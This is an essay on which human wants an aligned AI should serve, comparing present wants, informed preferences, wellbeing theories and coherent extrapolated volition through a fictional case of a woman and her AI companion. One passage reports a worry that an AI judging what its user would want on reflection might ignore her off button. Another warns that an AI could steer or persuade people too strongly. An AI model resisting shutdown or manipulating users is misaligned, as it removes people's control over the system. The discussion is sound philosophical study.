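# Present wants, long-run outcomes and how to define wellbeing for AI systems

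## The argument and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. In 1960, before the field existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who set a machine to work, and cannot effectively interfere with it afterwards, had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes this warning and divides the problem into a technical part, how to build a system that reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, deciding what it ought to do.

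The normative part is hard because people often want things that turn out badly for them or for others. Population is the standard example. Each couple may decide freely and sensibly how many children to have, and the population may still shrink for generations or grow beyond what its land and water can support, even though nobody chose that result. An AI system that helps people get what they want, one person at a time, may help bring it about.

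### The argument in four steps

1. An aligned AI system should do what we want.
2. "What we want" has several readings.
3. In some cases those readings lead to different acts.
4. So in those cases the instruction "do what we want" is incomplete until somebody chooses a reading.

The conclusion leaves open which reading is right, and it does not imply that people are mistaken about what they want. Someone who thinks an AI system should carry out requests exactly as users make them has chosen a reading, and for that person the instruction is complete.

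The second premise is the easiest to support. Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests or wellbeing, and the moral values of an individual or a society. King Midas's request that everything he touched turn to gold is an example of an instruction that differs greatly from the intention behind it.

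People use several of these terms interchangeably in everyday speech, so this report defines each one. A want is any present desire, whether or not the person would endorse it on reflection. A preference ranks one option above another and may differ from a present want. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from the person's choices. An informed preference is what the person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and had reflected on them.

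Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute the first premise in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, rejecting the idea that alignment consists in satisfying preferences. They propose that each system meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. But whoever negotiates the standard for a good assistant still has to decide what the assistant should do for a person who asks for one thing tonight and hopes for another in ten years.

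Another objection is that the question can wait. *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, a LessWrong post, defends vague talk of "values", arguing that the hard problem is pointing a mind at any target at all, while arguments about which target are easy to start and never end. This has some force as advice on the order of research. But Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load the values later. The usual training methods reward a system for maximising a quantity, which suits moral theories that maximise something but suits theories of rights rather badly. And systems in daily use already act on some interpretation of "values", whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

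An AI system should often just ask the person what they want. But the answer is a preference stated by one person at one moment, so a designer who relies on asking has already decided part of how to define wellbeing.

### An invented case

Ruth is 30 and says she wants two children. She spends her evenings with an AI companion, a chatbot built to act as a friend or partner, and she rates it highly. At 45 she has no children and says she is content. Many people live the same way, and the population shrinks.

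To illustrate the last step, suppose a quarter of women have no children and the rest have two each, for an average of 1.5 births per woman. Replacement fertility, the average that keeps a population constant without migration, is about 2.1 where child mortality is low. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation would be nearly 30 percent smaller than the one before.

Ruth is fictional, but evenings like hers are plausible. In 2024 the companion platform Character.AI was receiving 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of Google Search's volume, according to company figures cited in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). The paper also describes a blogger's account of falling in love with an AI system without expecting or wanting to, and feeling powerless to resist.

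An AI trying to serve Ruth well could have taken several approaches. It could have gone on being good company. It could have mentioned, when she was 33, that she used to talk about children, and asked whether she still wanted them. It could have kept the evenings short, or nudged her towards places where she might meet someone. A system that considered the whole population might have nudged everybody, including people who had never mentioned children.

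The story deliberately leaves out whether the companion made any difference, since Ruth might have had no children anyway. It also leaves out how she came to be content. She may have changed her mind, or she may have an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what she could get. Both facts matter, but they would not settle whether the AI served her badly. Even if she would have had two children without the companion and been exactly as content at 45, the answer would still depend on whether the plan she had at 30 counts for anything once she no longer cares about it.

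### Four ambiguities

Ruth's case is hard because "what we want" is ambiguous in four ways. Grill draws nearly the same distinctions in his lecture slides, *Alignment with What Values?*: wants versus interests, current versus future wants, and individuals versus groups. He adds future or potential people as a further problem.

The ambiguity of time is between what a person wants now and what she will want later. At 30 Ruth wants children, but at 45 she does not miss them. Grill points out that most people would refuse a machine that maximised the total of their satisfied wants over their whole lives, because they care more about what they want now and because some control over one's own future is part of autonomy. But giving full weight to Ruth's present wants requires specifying whether "present" means when she makes the plan or when she opens the app.

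Source means where the evidence comes from: what a person says, what she chooses, or what she would endorse on reflection. Ruth says "two children", chooses the companion and has perhaps never reflected on the two together. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, since they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. That is a reason to look beyond Ruth's choices, but not to trust her words instead, because stated preferences can have the same faults.

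The level may be each person or everyone together. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct goals, which are those of whoever operates the system, from social goals, which include its effects on everyone else. The gap between the levels is unusually wide for births, because hardly anyone thinks about the total. As *AI alignment shouldn’t be conflated with AI moral achievement* observes, population growth is usually a by-product of people wanting a family. Population decline is also usually a by-product of what people want for their own families. Ruth has no preference about the size of the next generation for an AI to discover by studying her evenings, though she might well form one if asked.

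The last issue is membership, or whether "we" covers only people alive now or also those to come. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing, and argues that a system that learns from living people will probably give future generations little weight unless designers include them from the outset. Gabriel allows that living people may care about their descendants, so that present preferences include some concern for the future, but he expects this concern to fade as the descendants grow more distant. Population complicates the question because the choices under dispute help to decide who will exist, whereas in most disputes about standing the excluded group exists, or will exist, whatever happens.

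By contrast, suppose someone resolves in the morning to eat less, then asks an AI at midnight to order crisps. The system has to weigh the person's earlier resolution against their present request, but it faces no serious question about society or people not yet born.

| Ambiguity | The question | Late-night snack | Ruth and the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Now or later? | The morning's resolution or the midnight craving | The plan at 30, the evenings, or contentment at 45 |
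| Source | Said, chosen or endorsed on reflection? | "I want to eat less" or the order for crisps | "Two children" or the companion |
| Level | Each person or everyone together? | Hardly arises | One life that suits her, or a total nobody chose |
| Membership | People alive now, or also those to come? | Does not arise | The next generation, whose size is at stake |

Two options for time, three for source, two for level and two for membership would give 24 readings if the choices were independent. They are not fully independent, because people who do not yet exist have said and chosen nothing. Anyone who counts them has to rely on a guess about what they would endorse, or on some idea of what would be good for them. A designer who accepts only observed behaviour as evidence therefore excludes future people, perhaps without noticing.

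### Value specification

Choosing a reading and building it into a system is value specification, which means stating what an AI system should aim at or the standard by which people should judge it. This may take the form of written rules, a mathematical objective or feedback during training, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate higher. The form does not determine the aim. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a reward function, which scores how well a system is doing, can accommodate any of Gabriel's six targets with minor modifications.

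Two AI companies have published specifications that differ on this point. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, lists what a model should attend to when helping someone: immediate desires, final goals, unspoken standards, autonomy and wellbeing, including long-term flourishing. It accepts reliance on the model where the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it. For Ruth, this suggests a companion that keeps talking to her and also takes an interest in the rest of her life. The list has no weights, and the document warns against both paternalism and fostering dependence, so how much interest to take is left to judgment.

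OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command, in which models follow instructions from the company, developers and users in order of authority. Benefiting humanity is the company's aim but, in its words, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The stated reason is respect for human autonomy, because a company that trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would be deciding moral questions for a great many people. This is a defensible choice about level, and a model built this way would not try to raise the birth rate on its own initiative.

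OpenAI thinks designers cannot hand the choice to a sufficiently intelligent machine, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. Baum reaches the same conclusion by examining coherent extrapolated volition, some researchers' proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if it were better informed and wiser. Somebody must first tell the AI whose volition to extrapolate, how to identify it and how to combine the results. Baum compares this to deciding who may vote on who may vote. In many countries, women gained the vote only when an all-male electorate agreed to it.

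### Wellbeing and its three families of theories

One apparent solution is to aim for wellbeing, how well a life goes for the person living it, instead of the satisfaction of wants. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts wellbeing with goods such as wealth, which are valuable only as a means to something else. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, a division that goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

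Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this account, if Ruth enjoyed her evenings and is content at 45, her life has gone well, unless children would have brought her more enjoyment.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Parfit's wording, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes to criticise the division, refers to the desires a person has throughout life. A desire theorist must therefore decide how much Ruth's wish for children counts once she no longer has that wish.

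Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people beyond any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. On this view, we can't tell from Ruth's contentment alone whether parenthood belongs on the list or whether an AI companion can supply friendship.

So even after the move to wellbeing, the dispute about time and source recurs within the theory. The move doesn't help with level or membership, because a theory of what is good for one person has no rule for weighing her good against another's, or for deciding whether people who may never exist have a claim. Gabriel makes the same objection to aligning AI with interests.

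### Poor evidence and the wrong standard

Critics of preference-based AI often make two separate claims at once. The first is that wants are poor evidence of preferences, so what Ruth says or does tonight is an unreliable guide to how she ranks the ways her life could go. The second is that having one's preferences satisfied is not the same as wellbeing, so her life might go badly even if she got exactly what she ranked highest.

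A standard model of choice in machine learning, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticise, helps to keep the claims apart. It gives the probability that a person chooses an option *c* as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U is a number for how strongly she prefers an outcome, E[U(c)] is the value she can expect from the option, and β is how consistently she picks the option with the highest expected value. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks that option. An AI system observes her choices and infers U from them. The claim about evidence is that this inference often fails. In the evenings, Ruth could choose between the companion and a quiet flat, but never between the companion and two children. The claim about wellbeing is that U would measure the wrong thing even if the system recovered it perfectly.

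Parfit's example of addiction, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, challenges the second claim. It involves a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and whose supply is free and endless. Taking it would add a satisfied desire to every day of a person's life without making her preferences any harder to know, yet it is hard to see what she has gained. Desire theorists can answer that desires about the shape of a whole life, such as the desire not to be an addict, take priority. They have a harder time with John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who, fully informed, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that grass-counting would be the best life for her, while others think the case refutes the theory.

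The two claims call for different remedies. Someone who accepts only the first will want better evidence, such as longer observation, more precise questions, or an estimate of what Ruth would prefer on reflection. Someone who accepts the second will want a standard other than her preferences, and has to explain what entitles a designer to apply it to a woman who says she is content. Someone could also reject both claims and hold that Ruth's words and choices are good enough evidence of what she prefers, and that an AI should serve her preferences.

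## The case for taking wants as people express them

The simplest rule for an AI system is to take people at their word. If Ruth says she wants company tonight, the system keeps her company, and if she says at 45 that her life suits her, nobody is in a position to correct her. The rule's best defenders accept that people can be wrong about themselves, but think that whoever overrules a person is more likely to be wrong and has less right to decide.

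### Mill on knowledge and interest

John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He separates conduct that affects other people, which society may regulate, from conduct that concerns only the person herself. He gives two reasons for leaving decisions about the second kind to her. She cares most about how her life goes, while other people's interest in it is trifling unless they are close to her. Even the most ordinary person also has far better means of knowing her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else. An outsider has to rely on generalisations about what is good for people, which may be false and, even when true, are easy to misapply to a particular case.

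Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct was that, when the public does interfere, it will probably do so "wrongly, and in the wrong place". He argued that a majority is usually a fair judge of people's duties to others, because its members only have to work out how some conduct would affect themselves. But when they judge how somebody else should live, they are giving their opinion of what is good for other people. Often they don't consider even that, because many people treat any conduct they dislike as an injury to themselves.

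Mill wished that politeness allowed people to give each other more advice. He thought friends could offer a person reasons and encouragement, and even press these on her, as long as she made the final decision. He thought any mistakes she made against their advice would do far less harm than letting them force her into what they considered good for her.

Mill's claim that people know their own circumstances best is weaker against an AI companion than it was against a Victorian magistrate, because a companion that has read every message Ruth has sent for years may remember things about her that she has forgotten. His point about generalisations holds up better. A company that trains its model to discourage long evening conversations applies one presumption about good lives to millions of users, and for some of them those conversations are the best part of the day. There is also little reason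 to think the company cares about Ruth's life as much as she does.

### Preference autonomy and consumer sovereignty

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defended what he called preference autonomy, the principle that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. This principle rules out a fact about Ruth's good that doesn't depend on what she wants, a possibility that the points above leave open.

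Harsanyi argued partly by criticising the alternatives. He rejected hedonism because people don't always seek their own pleasure. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, mainly wants to please the friend. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that certain states of mind, such as those involved in friendship or the appreciation of art, have intrinsic worth. Harsanyi objected that people want other things too, and he could not see how anyone would prove that they shouldn't. He thought that when we say a man wants something bad for him, we can only mean that it conflicts with his own deeper preferences. He therefore allowed a person's informed preferences to override her mistaken ones, which goes beyond taking people at their word but still judges their wants only by their own standards.

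Harsanyi also gave free choice a value of its own. Suppose one course of action leads to an outcome with social utility W₁, and another leads to a worse outcome, W₂. If V is the utility of being free to choose, he counted the worse course as permissible so long as

W₂ + V ≥ W₁

He used this to explain why it should be morally permissible for people to read a book for fun when they could be helping the poor. One could extend the idea to an AI that offers to improve Ruth's evenings by arranging them for her, since she would lose V. But V is finite, so a large enough improvement would outweigh it, and Mill did not allow that trade in a person's own concerns.

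Economists have a related principle, consumer sovereignty, which holds that consumers' choices should determine what an economy produces. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that scholars usually trace the term to a 1936 book by the economist William Harold Hutt. Hutt was mostly concerned with who should hold power in a free society, and paid little attention to efficiency or to maximising consumers' welfare. *W.H. Hutt and the conceptualization of consumers’ sovereignty* describes his principle as a reworking of Mill's sovereign individual for an age of consumers. Hutt's reasoning suggests that an AI company takes power from its users when it decides which of their wants deserve satisfaction, even if it decides wisely.

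### Sugden on inconsistent wants

People's choices often change with how the options are described, so an AI that is meant to respect what people choose may face two conflicting choices. Many behavioural economists respond by asking what a person would choose if she had perfect information, attention and self-control. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden criticised this approach for assuming that every person contains a consistent, rational agent whose judgement is distorted by a faulty psychology. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he complains that nobody has explained how this inner agent is supposed to reason. A person's sense of what matters in life may depend on the moment as much as her shopping choices do.

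Sugden discusses an experiment in which people said how much a future payment was worth to them today. In one version they saw the final sum, and in the other they saw the amount invested and the rate of return, from which they could calculate the same sum. For instance, £100 invested at 7 percent a year grows to £197 in ten years. Some people misunderstood compound interest and gave a different value in each version, and the researchers treated the value based on the final sum as correct. Sugden replies that a sum and a rate are like two languages for describing the same investment, and neither is more correct than the other.

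Sugden's own standard is opportunity. He argues that having more options is in each person's interest, even if her preferences are inconsistent. A 30-year-old and her financial adviser can both see that a bigger pension is better for her without knowing whether she will spend it on a cruise or on dementia care.

One worry is that traders will exploit people whose wants are inconsistent. Someone who will pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A again can repeat these trades until her money runs out, which economists call a money pump. *The opportunity criterion*, an earlier paper of Sugden's, models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from such consumers. In equilibrium the economy still meets his standard, so on one interpretation the money pumps are benign overall. But the model assumes that traders compete, and someone deeply attached to one AI companion may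 not readily switch to another.

In *Taking psychology seriously*, Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo welcome Sugden's approach but find it insufficient, because people also need a sense of competence and control over their lives. Sugden answers that this sense, like health, contributes to wellbeing, and that people can pursue it with the opportunities they have.

### An AI that tries to do what its operator wants

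The idea that a system should satisfy its user's preferences is widespread in AI research. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list it among four linked theses and observe that most approaches to alignment, including RLHF, assume at least two of them. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more modest version, defining an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do.

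Christiano compared such a system to a human assistant. If she buys apples for her employer when he prefers oranges, she is still aligned with him, because she was trying to get him what he wants. The definition concerns her motives, not her knowledge or ability. An aligned system would also try to find out what its operator wants, and would ask whenever the decision mattered enough to justify the interruption. Christiano admitted that "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". Wei Dai objected that the definition treats some urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation, as mere questions of competence.

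Christiano proposed that AI systems serve short-term preferences, meaning preferences about what the system should do next. A system that guessed at Ruth's ultimate values and pursued them for decades could do great harm if the guess were slightly wrong. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that short-term preferences are safer because they include wanting to know what one's AI is doing, to correct its mistakes and to stay in control of it. These preferences are easy to predict, since a system doesn't have to know Ruth well to guess that she doesn't want it to lie to her, or that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button. Mistakes should also shrink over time, because even a system with a rough idea of her preferences can tell that she wants it to have a better one.

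In a later online exchange, Christiano explained that by "short-term preferences" he meant short-term preferences on reflection: what a person would want the system to do next if she had plenty of time to think about it, which may differ from her first impulse. Another participant asked whether such a system would feed people sweets, since on reflection they do like the taste and refuse only for long-term reasons. Christiano answered that people can rank tonight's outcomes by their later consequences. Somebody else pointed out that a chess program may rate one move best at first glance and another best after a long search, though both ratings are only about the next move. Similarly, a person who orders crisps at midnight may, after a little thought, want the AI to remind her of her diet, but she probably doesn't want it to control what she eats.

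The phrase "on reflection" leaves open who decides what Ruth would want on reflection. Wei Dai pointed out that a system might conclude that she would want it to keep running, and then ignore the off button. Christiano replied that designers might want to make systems always respect such controls as a safeguard, even where people would on reflection prefer otherwise. This safeguard brings his proposal close to Mill's position, since the AI can advise Ruth but she decides. Without it, the AI could overrule her based on its own judgement of what she would want on reflection. Christiano also acknowledged that such systems have only as much foresight as their users, though he thought this was partly why they would be robust.

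### False beliefs

People often want something only because they have the facts wrong. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi imagines a man with pneumonia who asks for one medicine because he thinks it is the best, when only a different one would cure him. If his doctor gives him the one he asked for, he will stay ill.

Defenders of expressed wants reply that the doctor should tell him. Mill's example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible but not certain, he alone can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, and the passer-by should only warn him. Mill would also let the law require warning labels on poison, since no buyer can wish not to know that it is poisonous, but he would not make every buyer get a doctor's certificate. An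 AI that talks to people is nearly always like a passer-by who has time to give a warning.

Sugden adds that anyone who proposes to correct people's errors should first get those people to agree that these are errors. Most people would admit that they do not read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they may welcome a regulator who makes companies display the important clauses. By contrast, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules for cars by arguing that buyers give too little attention to running costs. Sugden asks whether the buyers agree. If they do not, the case for the rules cannot rest on their own judgement.

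This reply works well for the man with pneumonia, but it relies on a clear line between informing people and steering them. An AI chooses which facts to mention, when and how often. Wei Dai has warned that AI systems sincerely trying to help could come up with arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Mill was thinking of advice from other people, whom a person can contradict or avoid. His rule against compulsion would not constrain an AI that could talk Ruth into almost anything, because it would never have to compel her.

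### Addiction

An addict may already have all the facts, so more information may not help. Harsanyi would treat whatever the addict himself concludes after careful thought as his real preference. If he decides that he would be better off without the drug, and shows that he means it by seeking medical help, then he really prefers to quit, even if he gives in whenever the urge comes. He may also decide, just as carefully, to keep taking it. Most dying patients would probably choose to keep taking addictive painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly.

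Harsanyi's answer leaves the decision with the addict, but an AI that granted each request would still supply the drug. The addict could tell the AI one morning to refuse him that night. If he then asked for the drug, he would be going against his own earlier instruction, much like the dieter ordering crisps. Economists call this conflict time inconsistency, and taking people at their word does not settle which of the two requests the AI should follow. Following the morning's instruction seems reasonable, since he gave it with this situation in mind, but doing so ranks some of his statements above others.

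Sugden's account is less helpful for people who want to constrain their own future choices. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) objects that his standard presupposes that people who are unsure of their future preferences will reject any kind of self-constraint. Replying to other critics, Sugden concedes that he says little in his book about people who recognise their own self-control problems, and that he may have been too casual in doubting that there are many of them. An addict who never asks for help is an even harder case. Mill made exceptions for children and for people too agitated or absorbed to reflect, but otherwise he accepted that some adults would ruin themselves. He even opposed taxing drink purely to discourage drinkers.

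Mill was more willing to restrict people who sell alcohol than people who drink it. He thought people should generally be free to advise others to do anything those others are allowed to do. He was less sure about advisers who make a living from their advice, such as keepers of gambling houses, and he left that case undecided. But he called alcohol dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness a real evil, and he thought it justified restrictions on them that would otherwise violate liberty. A company that earned more the longer Ruth talked to its AI companion would have a similar interest in keeping her talking.

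### Choices that cannot be undone

Mill thought that the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We respect a person's choices because we respect his freedom, and this choice would end it. A free choice is also evidence that the person finds the result at least bearable, but a slave's staying is not, because he cannot leave. Mill saw that this reasoning applies far beyond slavery, although ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. The reasoning supports an AI taking extra care with requests that close off later choices, perhaps by asking the person to confirm them after a delay.

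How this applies to Ruth is less clear, because she never makes one big decision. She can change her mind after any single evening, but by 45 the evenings may together have taken away her chance to have children. Having a child is also irreversible, so a general caution about permanent steps would not help her choose.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has suggested that a well-motivated AI would avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood people's values better. Wei Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions those were. Every action changes something permanently, and whether the change matters depends on what people care about. An AI could ask Ruth what she cares about, but it would need to do so early, because a reminder at 33 leaves her far more room to act than one at 43.

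### What people would use it for

Matthew Barnett predicts that if everyone had an AI that did what its owner wanted, people would use it mostly for their own consumption. He makes this prediction in the post where he describes population growth as a by-product of people wanting families. As evidence, he cites American household data from 2019, in which gifts and charity made up only 3.1 percent of spending, and notes that many people say they dislike animal suffering but still eat meat. He also doubts that an AI devoted to humanity at large would find many buyers, since employers want workers who work for them. He does not think selfishness is always bad, but he worries about animals and about AI systems that might be able to suffer.

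One commenter expected people to satisfy their selfish desires fairly easily once they were much richer, which would leave most resources for moral aims. Barnett replied that people are already far richer than their ancestors and not obviously more generous. Another commenter suggested that people would happily buy an AI that tricked them into sticking to their exercise plans, and that together they might build one that restrained their selfishness for the sake of their children and grandchildren. This second suggestion seems the better answer, because it does not depend on wealth making anyone kinder. But while each person can buy the exercise AI alone, building the other requires a collective decision, which an AI that serves one user at a time cannot make.

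Mill could accept Barnett's prediction, because he never claimed that free people would be generous. He defended people's freedom to make choices that concern only themselves, not a right to harm others.

### Ruth and the companion

On this view, the companion did nothing wrong by being good company, since Ruth wanted company and enjoyed it. It should have answered honestly whenever she asked about having children later. Mill would have been glad for it to raise the subject itself when she was 33. Christiano's version comes close to requiring this, because with a little thought Ruth would probably have wanted to know that time was getting short. The decision was then hers, and the companion would have been wrong to cut the evenings short against her wishes or secretly steer her towards places where she might meet someone, unless she had asked for that kind of push. If its maker designed it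 to keep her talking for profit, a government could restrict the maker without restricting her.

At 45 Ruth says she is content, and nobody else is entitled to say she is mistaken. If she had said she regretted her choice at 33, the regret would be real, but it would not show that the companion should have overruled her.

An AI also should not nudge the whole population to have more children. Mill did not regard having children as purely private, and he would even have let overcrowded countries restrict marriage, but he was worried about harm to the children and to other workers. Ruth has no children to harm, so her choice is closer to what he called "constructive injury", where someone breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person except perhaps herself. Mill thought society could tolerate this for the sake of freedom, though he was not considering a population that shrinks with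 every generation.

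## The case for what people would want if informed and reflective

Harsanyi let an addict's considered judgement override his craving, and Christiano wanted AI systems to serve what people would want on reflection. Some philosophers go further and define what is good for a person, say Ruth, as what she would want, or would want herself to want, once she knew the facts and had thought them through. Most people already reason this way in easy cases, such as Mill's example of the unsafe bridge.

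The philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a version of the idea in 1874. Rosati (1995), one of its main critics, calls the modern versions "Ideal Advisor" accounts because they judge a person's good by the advice an improved version of her would give. She explains that they are attractive because they seem to offer a standard for comparing very different lives, such as Ruth's life with children and her life without them, even if nobody could apply that standard when choosing.

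### True preferences and Brandt's therapy

Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are those his behaviour shows, including any based on mistakes. His true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally. The man with pneumonia has a manifest preference for the medicine he asks for and a true preference for the one that would cure him.

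This definition doesn't explain how to find out what someone's true preferences are. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, at times when they bear on what she wants. Nobody praises or scolds her, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence her desires. A desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. Brandt summarized the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995).

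Suppose a man has feared dogs since one bit him when he was four, and each time he passes a dog he reminds himself how rarely they bite. If his fear fades, it depended on one untypical dog. But Brandt has to call the fear rational if it never fades, even though it may have survived only because he acquired it so young. Nobody can know which desires would survive this treatment without trying it, and hardly anyone has tried it on a desire as big as wanting a family.

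### Railton and the thirsty traveller

A fully informed version of a person may not want the things the actual person needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed counterpart has no wish to, since she already knows. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by defining what is good for a person, A, as what her counterpart, A+, would want A to want if A+ were about to find herself in A's position. A+ is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of her body, mind, history and circumstances.

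Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which people often can't detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids and how quickly they would help, so he would want Lonnie to want them. An AI that asked Lonnie what he wanted would bring him the milk. A doctor would know more about Lonnie's condition than Lonnie does, contrary to Mill's view that people know their own condition best.

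In Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available. Asking what Lonnie-Plus would approve of is a way of finding out what those facts imply, but his approval does not make the fluids good. Railton accepts that some people's makeup may lead them to flourish on things the rest of us find repulsive. He would rather call those things immoral or ugly than deny that they are good for the person.

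He also holds that what is good for a person at a given time depends on facts that hold at that time. He leaves aside the questions that arise when a person's interests change, so his account doesn't settle whether an AI should plan for Ruth's good at 30 or at 45.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied similar reasoning to the goals of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one containing a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. He would want box B if he knew this, and Yudkowsky calls that want Fred's "volition". Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him, because a friend who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond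 into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time.

The Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred who doesn't. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and somebody asks what he would want a superintelligence to do. Answering would take him years of education, and different educations might produce Freds with different answers. Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how reliable such an extrapolation is:

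- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate, his volition has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If Fred would reject a banana when given one and complain when not given one, his volition is muddled.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

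Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends the idea to humanity. An AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

Fred would choose box B if he just knew more. The clause about the people we wish we were covers a different case, in which Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred believes he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of his volition. The AI also has to model how people influence one another, since someone who reasoned alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

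A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent, because agreement here doesn't mean a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop us from destroying what we have. When people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer.

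Yudkowsky didn't want people to treat each other this way. He thought we are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives for their own good, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that. He judged powerful machines differently, and thought that a genie that warns Fred his wish is deadly, then grants it because Fred tells it to stop arguing, has done something close to murder. Mill, by contrast, would have let an adult who understood a warning take his own risks.

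### What became of the proposal

In the essay, Yudkowsky calls it "already obsolete" because his thinking had changed within two days. He had confused an initial procedure for asking humanity what it wanted the AI to do with a pleasant way for people to live, in which the AI would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes indefinitely. He now meant CEV only as the initial procedure, and humanity's answer might be to replace it with something else. He also demoted his rules about how much agreement the AI would need, fearing that they would make the starting procedure too hard to change.

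In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky still treats the central idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the main thing he has to say about building a friendly AI. His fullest later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, provided its makers can reliably align it with very complicated goals. He thinks their first superintelligence should carry out limited tasks instead, because CEV is an open-ended mission and even phrases like "know more" are hard to specify without making value judgements. No laboratory has built a superintelligence that pursues CEV.

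If people's extrapolated wishes don't agree on something, such as pizza toppings, Arbital recommends that the AI leave it alone. If they seem to agree on nothing, not even on avoiding being killed, the designers have probably chosen a poor way of extrapolating them. This seems right in both examples. But a designer who keeps revising the method until people agree may be building in the agreement she hoped to find.

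Combining people's wishes could also go badly wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simulated parliament in which different views bargain. In one version, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to this version in a note added in 2023. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. Everyone else might then give that 1 percent whatever they demanded to avoid the risk of one of them becoming dictator. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who couldn't see this problem wasn't fit to implement CEV, possibly including himself.

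### Can anyone compare whole lives?

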